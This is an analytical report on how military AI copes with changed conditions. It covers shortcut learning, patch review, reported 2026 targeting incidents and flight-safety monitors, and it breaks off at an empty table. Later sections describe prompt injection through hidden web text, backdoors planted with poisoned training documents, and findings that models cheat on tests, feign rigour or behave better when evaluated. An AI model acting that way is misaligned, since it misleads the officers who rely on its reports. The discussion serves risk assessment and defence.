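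| (1, 0) | 0 | ε² | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | ε²/2 | 0.5 |

If ε is 0.2, the shortcut reduces the worst damage an attack can do from 0.04 to 0.02, but adds 0.5 to the average error once conditions change. Adversarial training would still produce a model that uses the shortcut. According to Moayeri and colleagues' general formula, no other pair of weights does better against this attacker if the measurements follow a bell curve and ε is below about 1.1.

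The result depends on what the attacker can do. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every measurement by up to ε at once instead of splitting the budget among them. Both pairs of weights then allow a squared error of ε², so the shortcut gives no protection. The shortcut helps again if its values are larger, because the model can then give it a smaller weight, which reduces the effect of a change of ε. If x₂ is three times x₁ in training, for example, weights of (0, ⅓) predict perfectly and limit the squared error to ε²/9.

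Moayeri and colleagues then tested real image networks. They compared twenty models, covering two network sizes trained against ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks at five strengths each, with ordinary versions of the same networks. One test used pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same kind of object or from pictures chosen at random. The more a model relies on backgrounds, the more its accuracy falls from the first set to the second. This fall was larger than the ordinary version's in nine of the ten models trained against ℓ₂ attacks and in five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The larger network with the strongest ℓ₂ training lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 per cent for its ordinary version.

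A test with birds had a similar outcome. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of land birds appeared over land and 95 per cent of water birds over water, but half of the test pictures had the wrong background. All ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than their ordinary versions did on these mismatched pictures, where relying on the background gives the wrong answer. The extra losses did not appear when Moayeri and colleagues used noise and blur, which leave objects on their usual backgrounds. Accuracy then fell roughly in line with each model's accuracy on normal pictures.

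In a reversed version of the experiment, small pictures had a slight red or green tint that usually matched the right answer. Networks trained on these pictures resisted attacks better than networks trained on pictures with uninformative tints, as long as the tint kept its meaning in the test. A security tester who ran only that test would have approved of networks relying on the tint.

This evidence comes from photographs and fairly old networks, and no one has shown the effect for radar images of tanks. Half of the ℓ∞ models in the background test relied on backgrounds no more than ordinary models did. In a larger network, ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce that reliance, which the theory does not explain. Still, vehicle recognition is a likely place for the problem to occur, because the radar experiments showed how much such networks already depend on the ground.

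Some evidence points the other way. Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of near-identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models did better than their accuracy on single frames would predict, by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. However, their accuracy on single frames was lower to begin with, and for ResNet-50, a common type of network, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on the other. The adversarially trained models were more consistent across similar frames, but the ordinary models gave more correct answers. The result is also compatible with Moayeri's, because neighbouring frames usually show the same background, so a model that uses the background as a shortcut can keep doing so.

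Later research has narrowed down when the conflict arises. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed simple models whose training data contained a shortcut. They found that the conflict persists in many cases, but training on ℓ∞ alterations can reduce reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut is only moderately reliable in the training data. This can happen even with a very reliable shortcut if the true signal is easier to learn. For the drone, a tank's shape would have to be easier to learn than gravel. Their experiments confirmed the theory on artificial data built to match it, so its practical value is unknown. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training has also helped with changed conditions outside vision.

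New training methods may reduce the conflict. *Generalist++* (2025) describes one that combines several separately trained learners into a single model, and tests it on pictures with changes such as altered brightness or glass blur. A version with more learners performed better on all four test sets. But these changes mostly leave backgrounds in place, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the method would help a tank detector when the terrain changes from gravel to grass.

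Resistance to attack can itself weaken when conditions change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models built to resist attacks, using 23 changes of data and six kinds of attack that the models had not trained against. When the data changed, resistance fell by between 18 and 31 per cent on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Models that resisted attacks well in familiar conditions usually did so in new ones too. But security still depends on conditions, and an enemy can wait to attack until they change, for example when it snows.

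### Urgent patches and renewed approval

Safety and security also conflict over how quickly to fix a known flaw. Security engineers want to install a patch, a small correction to software, as soon as it is ready. Safety engineers want to recheck the system first because any change could introduce new hazards, and the more harm the system could do, the more thorough they want the check to be. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl seminar saw this conflict as the key challenge in designing for safety and security together. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review after a substantial change to the algorithms, but someone has to judge whether an urgent fix is substantial.

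Li and Hankin use an imaginary pipeline to show how a security patch can cause harm. If a sensor reports abnormal pressure, a control centre must shut down a pump and a valve. An attacker jams the connections, so this protection fails, but a backup response still shuts everything down. Engineers then install a patch to defend against such attacks, and it accidentally blocks the backup. A quick check of the patched pipeline with its normal connections would miss the fault, which matters only when an attack disables the main protection.

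Delay has a cost too. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance each day of exploiting a flaw in the drone's radio software, and that one unchecked patch in 20 introduces an equally dangerous fault. If the review takes 30 days, the chance of an intrusion in that time is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Installing the patch at once, with its 5 per cent risk, is clearly better than waiting. If the review takes only three days, however, the chance of an intrusion is about 3 per cent and it is better to wait. A faster review therefore helps both professions. The daily chance of an intrusion is unlikely to stay constant, because, as Menon and Vidalis note, it changes when a flaw becomes public or a patch becomes available. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the patch fixed, which puts every unpatched drone at greater risk. A commander could also ground the drones during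 the review, but this would put them out of action without the enemy having to attack.

Recognition models make the choice harder. An ordinary patch may change a few lines of code, whose effects engineers can trace. Retraining can change most of the numbers inside a model, including those behind what it already did well. Suppose an enemy starts using printed patterns to fool the model, and the developers rush out a version with adversarial training. If testers check it on the old exercise ground, where the tanks still stand on gravel, they will find that it resists the patterns better, but not whether it now relies more on the gravel to recognize tanks.

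Reviewers can save time by dividing the system into parts and re-examining only the part that changed. Menon and Vidalis warn that approving a single part is valid only if the parts do not interfere with one another. The Dagstuhl seminar added that this approach works less well for security, because components that are each secure can still form an insecure system. After a fix to the drone's radio software, reviewers might reasonably skip retesting its image recognition if the two run on separate computers. If they share a computer, a flaw in the radio software could let an intruder alter the image labels.

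### Secrecy and independent testing

Independent testers can do more if they know how a system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that people who need very high confidence in a system must thoroughly understand the design and operation of its critical parts, as well as test it. For the drone, outside testers would want the training data, the model and a record of its past failures, but an enemy would want them too. Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, and participants in the Dagstuhl seminar complained that industry treats training data as a competitive advantage, which makes models harder to evaluate.

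Safety engineers traditionally share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Security engineers share information more cautiously, because news of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers exploit it elsewhere. The list of hazards in a safety assessment helps security engineers protect the system, but it would also help an enemy choose what to attack.

Secrecy is much more useful for some kinds of information than for others. In the RAND experiment on small pictures, hiding the network and its training data raised the defenders' accuracy by only ten points. Hiding the drone's weakness in haze could help far more, because an enemy who learned of it could use a smoke generator to raise the error rate from 1.78 to 40 per cent without understanding the software.

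But the drone's own operators need to know about the haze to avoid it. The Patriot crews in Iraq lacked similar knowledge because their training had left out the test results on misclassified targets. If every crew had received those results, more people could have leaked them, but crews would have had better reason to doubt the label on the screen.

Cryptographers mostly avoid this dilemma by publishing their designs and keeping only the key secret. Outsiders can then look for flaws, and if an enemy steals the key, the users replace it. A recognition model has no equivalent of a key. Its weakness in haze comes from its training, and the developers may need months to collect new pictures and retrain the model. If they published the weakness before then, the enemy could exploit it until the retraining was finished.

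A force can keep independent testing secret by giving security clearance and full access to testers who do not answer to the developers or to the officers who want the drone. The testers could publish their methods and keep the dangerous conditions secret. Outsiders would still have to trust the verdict, and an organisation can use the same secrecy to hide a flaw that is merely embarrassing. A government can sometimes disclose more, as Britain did when it published the Tornado inquiry's criticism of Patriot's classification rules, even though other countries also operated the system. Software companies often wait until a patch is ready before they describe a flaw. Armed forces could do the same with a recognition model, but they would first have to decide how much it must improve in haze before the flaw counts as fixed.

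## Are language models used in military planning reliable in new situations?

A language model's score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do another. A staff officer might use the same model to translate an intercepted message, summarise reports about a port and draft a plan of attack. Each task has its own error rate, and a plan may have no agreed right answer to count errors against. Testing a vehicle recognition model is simpler because it does only one task. Testers can show it 1,000 vehicles and count the wrong labels.

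Language models come with no written operating envelope like the drone's, and it would be hard to write one. A request about a well-known port may depend on a new abbreviation, an unusual dialect or a company founded last month, and no instrument warns the officer that the model's training data contained nothing similar. That data also ends at a certain date, so the model has information about later events only if someone supplies it. Its answers can be just as fluent on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones.

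Suppliers also replace these models often, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to field new ones within 30 days of their public release. In Ukraine, soldiers noticed when Maven's recognition models performed badly and told the developers. Officers can do the same with a language model, but some of what they learn will no longer apply once it is replaced by a model with different weaknesses.

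### Language models in the Iran campaign

Both kinds of model reportedly contributed to the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Foreign Policy in Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

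In military planning, an image recognition system might mark a missile launcher in a satellite picture, and a language model might search thousands of reports for mentions of a site or draft an entry for a target list.

The language model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used the company's tools in a major attack on Iran, hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using them. According to Futurism's *Moral Hazard*, the same newspaper reported that the military attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence that Claude had gathered. Claude has no sensors of its own, so "gathered" presumably means it searched or summarised what people and other systems had collected.

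These accounts do not separate the language model's role from that of image recognition. A strike that Maven "supported" might have begun with a label on a satellite image, a summary of reports or an old target list that the software only sorted. The figures show that the military used AI widely, but not how many targets depended on a language model or how often the model was wrong.

Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after a dispute over permitted uses and turned to OpenAI. Officers who learned Claude's weaknesses during a war may therefore have to plan the next operation with a model whose weaknesses they do not know.

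### A Chinese ship and its cargo

In spring 2026, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN's website on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error spread. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to rewrite the answer in the military's standard intelligence format. Officials stopped the operation after looking more closely at the evidence, when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship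 and aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

Using AI to format the report may have done as much damage as the wrong answer, because the standard format of an intelligence report suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Officials learned only shortly before the planned operation that AI had helped produce the report, according to extracts from CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

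Nuclear cargoes are also so rare that even an accurate model would raise mostly false alarms, as with the drone over the winter town. If one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, a model that recognises 95 per cent of such cargoes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. The analyst may have had a good reason to ask about this ship, which would make an alarm more likely to be correct. Even so, an alarm would justify further investigation but would be a very weak reason by itself to board the ship.

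The cause of the chatbot's error is not publicly known. It might have invented the cargo, misread an unfamiliar term or repeated a mistake from one of its sources, and each would need a different remedy. Three senators who asked for an investigation called it a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a statement that a model has made up. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is also unknown. The episode is good evidence that an unchecked answer can spread far within a military organisation, but it reveals little about how often chatbots misread cargo lists.

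### The school in Minab

American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The United States had classified the site as a military facility, but it had since become a school. An intelligence analyst noticed the change years before the war and recorded it in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military used to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders. These details come from Bloomberg's sources, as the Russian state outlet Vesti relayed them in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). Air Force Times cites people who told CNN that the military created the target's coordinates using outdated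 data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A later Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026) summarises these findings, but its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates them. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, which left AI's role unresolved.

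These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven could have recommended the site because the database was wrong, and a person could have approved the strike without checking. Palantir could then fairly say that its software worked as designed, and its critics could still fairly object that the military relied on it too much. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

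A language model may have had no part in the Minab strike, but the strike still illustrates a risk of using one, because a model that summarises a database repeats the database's errors in confident prose. A more capable model would not correct an entry marked "military" unless it also had access to the analyst's note. Software that searched both systems might have found the note, so better-connected AI could also have prevented the strike. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This will help only if Maven has access to newer information.

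### Why a human check may not catch the error

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team checking them one after another would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams would have had almost half an hour. The number of people who checked targets is not public, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets long before. But a check done years ago would not show that a barracks has since become a school.

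In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the retired general Jack Shanahan says the military's targeting profession declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the posts. He also says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Even people with enough time may not check properly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports and overlook signs of trouble it has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources.

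Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's normal behaviour made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, much the same effect as showing them only evidence that confirmed their views. An analyst who suspects a ship and discusses it with a chatbot could therefore become more confident in the suspicion even if it is wrong.

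Military staff have different training and more at stake, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. But experience may not protect them. The hunches that help experienced analysts identify rare exceptions matter most when a situation is new, and Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage analysts from following them.

Automation bias can make a reliable model more dangerous than an unreliable one when conditions change. Let r be the share of a model's answers that are right, c the share that staff check, and d the share of errors that a check reveals. Then

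share of answers that are wrong and get through = (1 − r) × (1 − c·d).

Suppose that checking a wrong answer reveals the error 90 per cent of the time. Staff who use model A check most of its answers because it is often wrong. Staff who use model B check few because they have rarely seen it fail. In a new situation, the accuracy of both models then falls to 70 per cent, but the staff check as often as they did before.

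| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in familiar situations | 90% | 98% |
| Answers that staff check | 80% | 10% |
| Errors that get through in familiar situations | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors that get through in the new situation | 8.4% | 27.3% |

Model B is the better choice until the situation changes, after which more than three times as many errors get through. In practice, staff would probably check more once they noticed the errors, but a single error might have been enough to cause the boarding of a Chinese ship.

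### Reliability and adaptation

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Pfaff concludes that the armed forces should focus less on the reliability of the model alone and more on how well the whole team of people and machines adapts.

Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for models that classify vehicles, because people can in principle check whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the model if it was wrong. Plans and predictions are harder to judge this way, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call a problem a "puzzle" if it has a right answer that more data can help to find, and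 a "mystery" if it has no objectively correct solution. For example, the position of an enemy brigade is a puzzle, but its commander's next move is closer to a mystery.

For mysteries, Pfaff proposes assessing the team's "fit" with its surroundings. Commanders would ask whether the team notices and presents the relevant information, whether it produces plausible explanations that people can act on, and whether it revises them in response to feedback. They would repeat the assessment in every round of decisions to check whether the team's understanding still matched events. For example, a team that expects the enemy to retreat might learn that enemy engineers are bringing up bridges. A team with poor fit would adjust the timetable of its pursuit, while a team with good fit would ask whether the enemy was retreating at all.

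This approach suits changing conditions because nobody has to predict the changes. Maven's history in Ukraine gives it some support, since the models failed in the snow but soldiers, developers and suppliers improved them together. However, Pfaff provides no experiment and no scale for measuring fit, so a commander could consider a team's fit good until it failed.

The two incidents of 2026 also involved puzzles. The ship had a particular cargo and the building in Minab was a school, so more reliable information would have helped in both cases. Pfaff compares a successful team to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard is too low for choosing targets, because a team can adapt after a mistaken strike but cannot undo it. Adaptation also depends on people being willing to doubt the software, and the Wharton findings suggest that using it makes them less willing.

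### Planted instructions and poisoned text

An enemy can also mislead a language model, without having access to it, by planting text in material the model will read. The model receives its user's instructions and the documents as a single stream of text, and it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. For example, an enemy could hide a sentence on a shipping company's website instructing any AI that reads the page to describe a certain cargo as harmless. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

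The chatbot in the Chinese ship case used public information, so an attacker may have been able to plant a hidden instruction there, although nobody has suggested that anyone did. An ordinary lie on the website might also have worked, but a human reader could have noticed it and would probably never have seen the hidden instruction. The danger is greater if the model is part of an agent that can send messages or change records, because a hidden instruction can then cause an action as well as a wrong answer.

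Poisoned training text affects a model earlier, while it is still learning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for small models and for larger ones trained on about 20 times as much text, so a larger training set gave little protection. But the planted behaviour was simple, and even the largest models in the study were much smaller than today's leading ones.

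A backdoor in a language model can be hard to remove. *Off Target* (2026), a report on misaligned models in national security by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the backdoors survived further safety training, including adversarial training. A military that tests only a finished model's answers could therefore miss a backdoor, so CNAS wants developers to provide verifiable evidence of how they trained the model.

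### Models that pursue the wrong aim

A model can also learn the wrong aim without enemy involvement. CNAS calls a system misaligned if it pursues objectives other than the intended ones, and gives the example of an experiment on a simple game. An agent was trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right. Aiming for the coin and aiming for the right-hand end had led to the same behaviour in training, so nobody could tell which aim the agent had learned until conditions changed.

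A recognition model that relies on the gravel under tanks has a similar problem, but it gives one wrong label at a time. A misaligned planning model could take many competent steps towards the wrong goal, and CNAS warns that making it more capable might only make the outcome worse. For instance, a model that had learned to win battles without regard to escalation might do well in every exercise that ended with the battle. *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy*, a literature review by Hou and Lax, also examines language models' tendency towards escalatory reasoning.

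CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, because situations are new and enemies try to disrupt the system. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and force. CNAS's argument is a reasonable inference rather than a finding, since it acknowledges that research on whether military settings make models misbehave more is limited. Much of the report's evidence also comes from 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced.

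Newer models still cheat in tests. In July, CNAS (2026) cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that cheating was involved in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested either cheated or tried to. These results come from demanding tests and are not error rates for military staff work, for which there are no comparable public figures. But staff who ask a model to check a target against three sources need to know whether it consulted them, and CNAS warns that models can learn to appear rigorous without being so.

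Tests may also make models look better than they are, because some models behave better when they detect an evaluation. CNAS recommends realistic test environments, and exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. It also advises agencies to consider buying models from at least two independent developers, so that one model can be used to check another. This could expose a backdoor in one model, or a cargo that one model invented. A second model would not have helped in Minab if both had used the same outdated database.

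## How can a system be designed to cope with conditions nobody foresaw?

Developers cannot list every condition that a war will bring, but they can train a system on a wide range of conditions, have it detect when conditions fall outside that range, give it a simple, safe fallback, or let it adapt. Each approach has a different weakness, so a system that has to work in combat will probably need more than one approach.

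### Preparing for the worst case

The simplest preparation is more varied training data. If the drone's developers add pictures of tanks on snow, grass and asphalt, the ground no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on it. But Lohn warns that training a model to handle one kind of shift can make it worse at handling another, so developers have to decide which conditions matter most.

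Ordinary training settles this by averaging. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and L(θ, x) for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on input x. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss under the expected conditions, P₀:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀.

Haze that occurs on 2 per cent of missions has little influence on this average, even if the model handles it very badly. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend a method from operations research, the mathematics of planning, that prepares for the worst case in a chosen set of conditions, 𝒫:

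min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from P.

This works like a game in which the developers choose a model and an opponent then picks the conditions in the set under which it performs worst. The opponent can represent an enemy or unlucky weather.

Suppose the developers are choosing between two models. Model A mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 40 per cent in haze. Model B, which they trained on more pictures taken in haze, mislabels 3 per cent in clear air and 15 per cent in haze. The better choice depends on how much haze the set allows.

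| Largest share of missions with haze | Worst error rate, model A | Worst error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.78% | 3.24% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 3.60% |
| 10% | 4.90% | 4.20% |
| 100% | 40% | 15% |

Model B becomes the better choice when the set includes haze on more than about 7 per cent of missions. The formula cannot determine how much haze the set should include. Dai and colleagues suggest basing the size of the set on past periods of stress. However, an army that has been at peace for years may have no record of how often an enemy would use smoke. They also suggest reporting ordinary and worst-case results together so that buyers can see how much the extra caution worsens ordinary performance. Here, it triples the number of errors on every clear day.

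*Assured Autonomy* offers a framework but does not test it on a military system. Even so, the method's main limit is clear from the formula. If 𝒫 contains only different amounts of haze, the result does not apply to snow. Worst-case training therefore helps when designers foresee a condition but cannot predict how often it will occur, and it gives no assurance about conditions they did not foresee.

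### Noticing unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input is designed to recognise that something has changed, even if nobody knew in advance what the change would be. According to Lohn, some detectors compare a new input with the training data, some measure how the model's confidence is spread over the possible answers, and others examine quantities inside the model. Detectors that rely on confidence are risky because a model can be confident and wrong, as the Air Force's experimental targeting model was.

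Even an imperfect detector can be useful. Take the drone software that mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles normally and 40 per cent in haze, which gave an average of 1.78 per cent. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of hazy missions and 5 per cent of normal ones, and a person takes over the labelling whenever it does. If the flags are otherwise unrelated to the errors, the software's remaining mistakes, as a share of all vehicles, are

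0.98 × 0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 0.10 × 40% ≈ 1.0%,

and the share of missions that people have to take over is

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 6.7%.

The software's errors fall by more than 40 per cent, but almost three-quarters of the flagged missions took place in normal conditions. People may begin to ignore the flags, as with other false alarms.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes of the people who take over. If they mislabel 1 per cent of vehicles in normal conditions and 10 per cent in haze, the total error rate is about 1.2 per cent. If they do as badly in haze as the software, the total is 1.78 per cent again and the detector has not reduced errors. This could easily happen with radar images, which people find hard to read.

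Developers can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then interrupt normal missions more often. Dai and colleagues advise setting the threshold by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of the people who review the flags. They also propose responses that become stricter as a problem persists. A first warning might limit what the system may do, repeated warnings might switch it to a more cautious mode, and a lasting problem might require it to get a person's permission for each action.

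A warning also has to come early enough to act on. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The monitor has to predict a breach of the safety limits while the pilot still has time to abandon the manoeuvre. Its designers calibrate it on simulated flights using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a warning threshold from examples with known outcomes. For instance, they could choose a threshold that would have given a warning before 95 per cent of the simulated breaches. The same rate can be expected on real flights only if they resemble the simulated ones, so a large enough shift can make both the monitor and the system it monitors unreliable.

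Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, as summarised in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), developers should define where a system may operate, detect when it has left that domain and trigger a safe fallback. Instruments can check some of these limits directly, such as a drone's height and satellite signal, but the drone needs a detector of unfamiliar input to notice an unusual kind of roof.

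Lohn argues that detecting "out of distribution" inputs, meaning those unlike the training data, is not good enough. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to swerve or stay on course even when it doesn't recognise what it sees. Lohn sees the same difficulty in military systems that have lost their communications, and in cyber defences that act too fast for people to intervene. A drone with radar could rely less on its camera when the picture looks unfamiliar, but the warning is of little use to a drone that has nothing else to rely on.

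### Falling back on a trusted controller

A run-time monitor tracks a system in use and switches control to a simpler, trusted fallback when the system is about to break a limit. This lets engineers use a complicated controller that they cannot fully verify, because safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, which they can check much more thoroughly.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a rescue less than two years after the Air Force installed the system in 2014. An instructor was making a third radio call for another F-16 to recover when the system took over and pulled that aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only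 the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain and a manoeuvre that engineers had tested beforehand, so it could work regardless of why the pilot had not reacted.

Switching fully to a fallback can be disruptive, especially for a fighter pilot who has to fly close to the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a more gradual monitor, Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test autonomous flight. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

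Guardrails repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately. It calculates the smallest safety margin, m, that the aircraft would have at any point in the turn, and also checks that the aircraft could complete it. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βm).

The constant β sets how abruptly the monitor takes over. If the margin falls below zero, λ stays at 1. With β at 0.5 and the margin measured in seconds, the fallback contributes less than 1 per cent of the command at a margin of ten seconds, 37 per cent at two seconds and all of it at zero.

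The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft cannot turn on the spot. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, R is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft that flies straight at a boundary and begins its turn one kilometre away will cross it, even though it was still in permitted airspace when the turn began.

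In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits included a boundary on the map, a height range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and a maximum force on the pilot of 4 g, or four times normal gravity. The pilot tried to break them, sometimes several at once. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the height limits, and the pilot regained control after turning away from them.

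The monitor also had faults. The force on the pilot exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model represented. Near the minimum height, the monitor intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. The monitor's model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The mathematical proof of safety applies to that model, so it covers the real aircraft only to the extent that the model is accurate. Changing conditions can therefore affect a monitor too, for instance if combat damage makes the aircraft turn more slowly.

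A human flew the aircraft in all these tests, so they don't show how Guardrails would work with an AI pilot. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor supervised a neural network that flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft. Such supervision could be valuable because a skilled AI pilot may still be unsafe. AI pilots won all five of their simulated dogfights against humans, but according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

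AI first flew the real X-62A in December 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In the first dogfights against a crewed F-16, in September 2023, safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. A small attack drone can't have this fallback because it has no room for a pilot.

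Monitors work well for flight because engineers can write the limits as formulas and instruments can measure the quantities in them. A monitor can easily check "Stay above 18,700 feet", but to check "Do not strike a civilian lorry" it would have to identify which lorries are civilian, which is the problem the recognition model was built to solve. A monitor can still enforce cruder limits, such as an area outside which the drone may not fire. But even that limit relies on the drone's measured position, so an enemy who spoofs the satellite signal can shift the permitted area on the ground without tampering with the monitor.

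### When stopping is dangerous

Civilian systems often stop when something goes wrong. A factory robot that halts when its sensors fail, for example, is usually safe. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that military systems often need to keep working at a reduced level, which engineers call graceful degradation, because inaction can itself cause a mission to fail.

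The risk an unmanned vehicle accepts by driving on should depend on the risk of stopping. Suppose dust covers one of its sensors while it is carrying wounded soldiers. In peacetime it should stop, even if driving on carries only a 1 per cent chance of hitting something. If it is under fire and has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed while it waits, driving on is safer.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Ensuring Safety of Software-based Systems in the Defense Domain* proposes an "emergency go button" for conditions nobody foresaw, and mentions tank crews whose lives may depend on a damaged system. The German research institute also wants systems to adjust how much risk they accept during a mission, so that they can follow stricter rules in training than in combat. Its page advertises the institute's services and gives no test results. If software decides when a situation is desperate enough to relax its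 limits, an enemy can try to make an ordinary situation look desperate. It would be safer for a commander to choose from a few tested modes.

The reconnaissance drone's developers could decide in advance what it should stop doing as conditions get worse:

| What the drone has lost | What it stops doing | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
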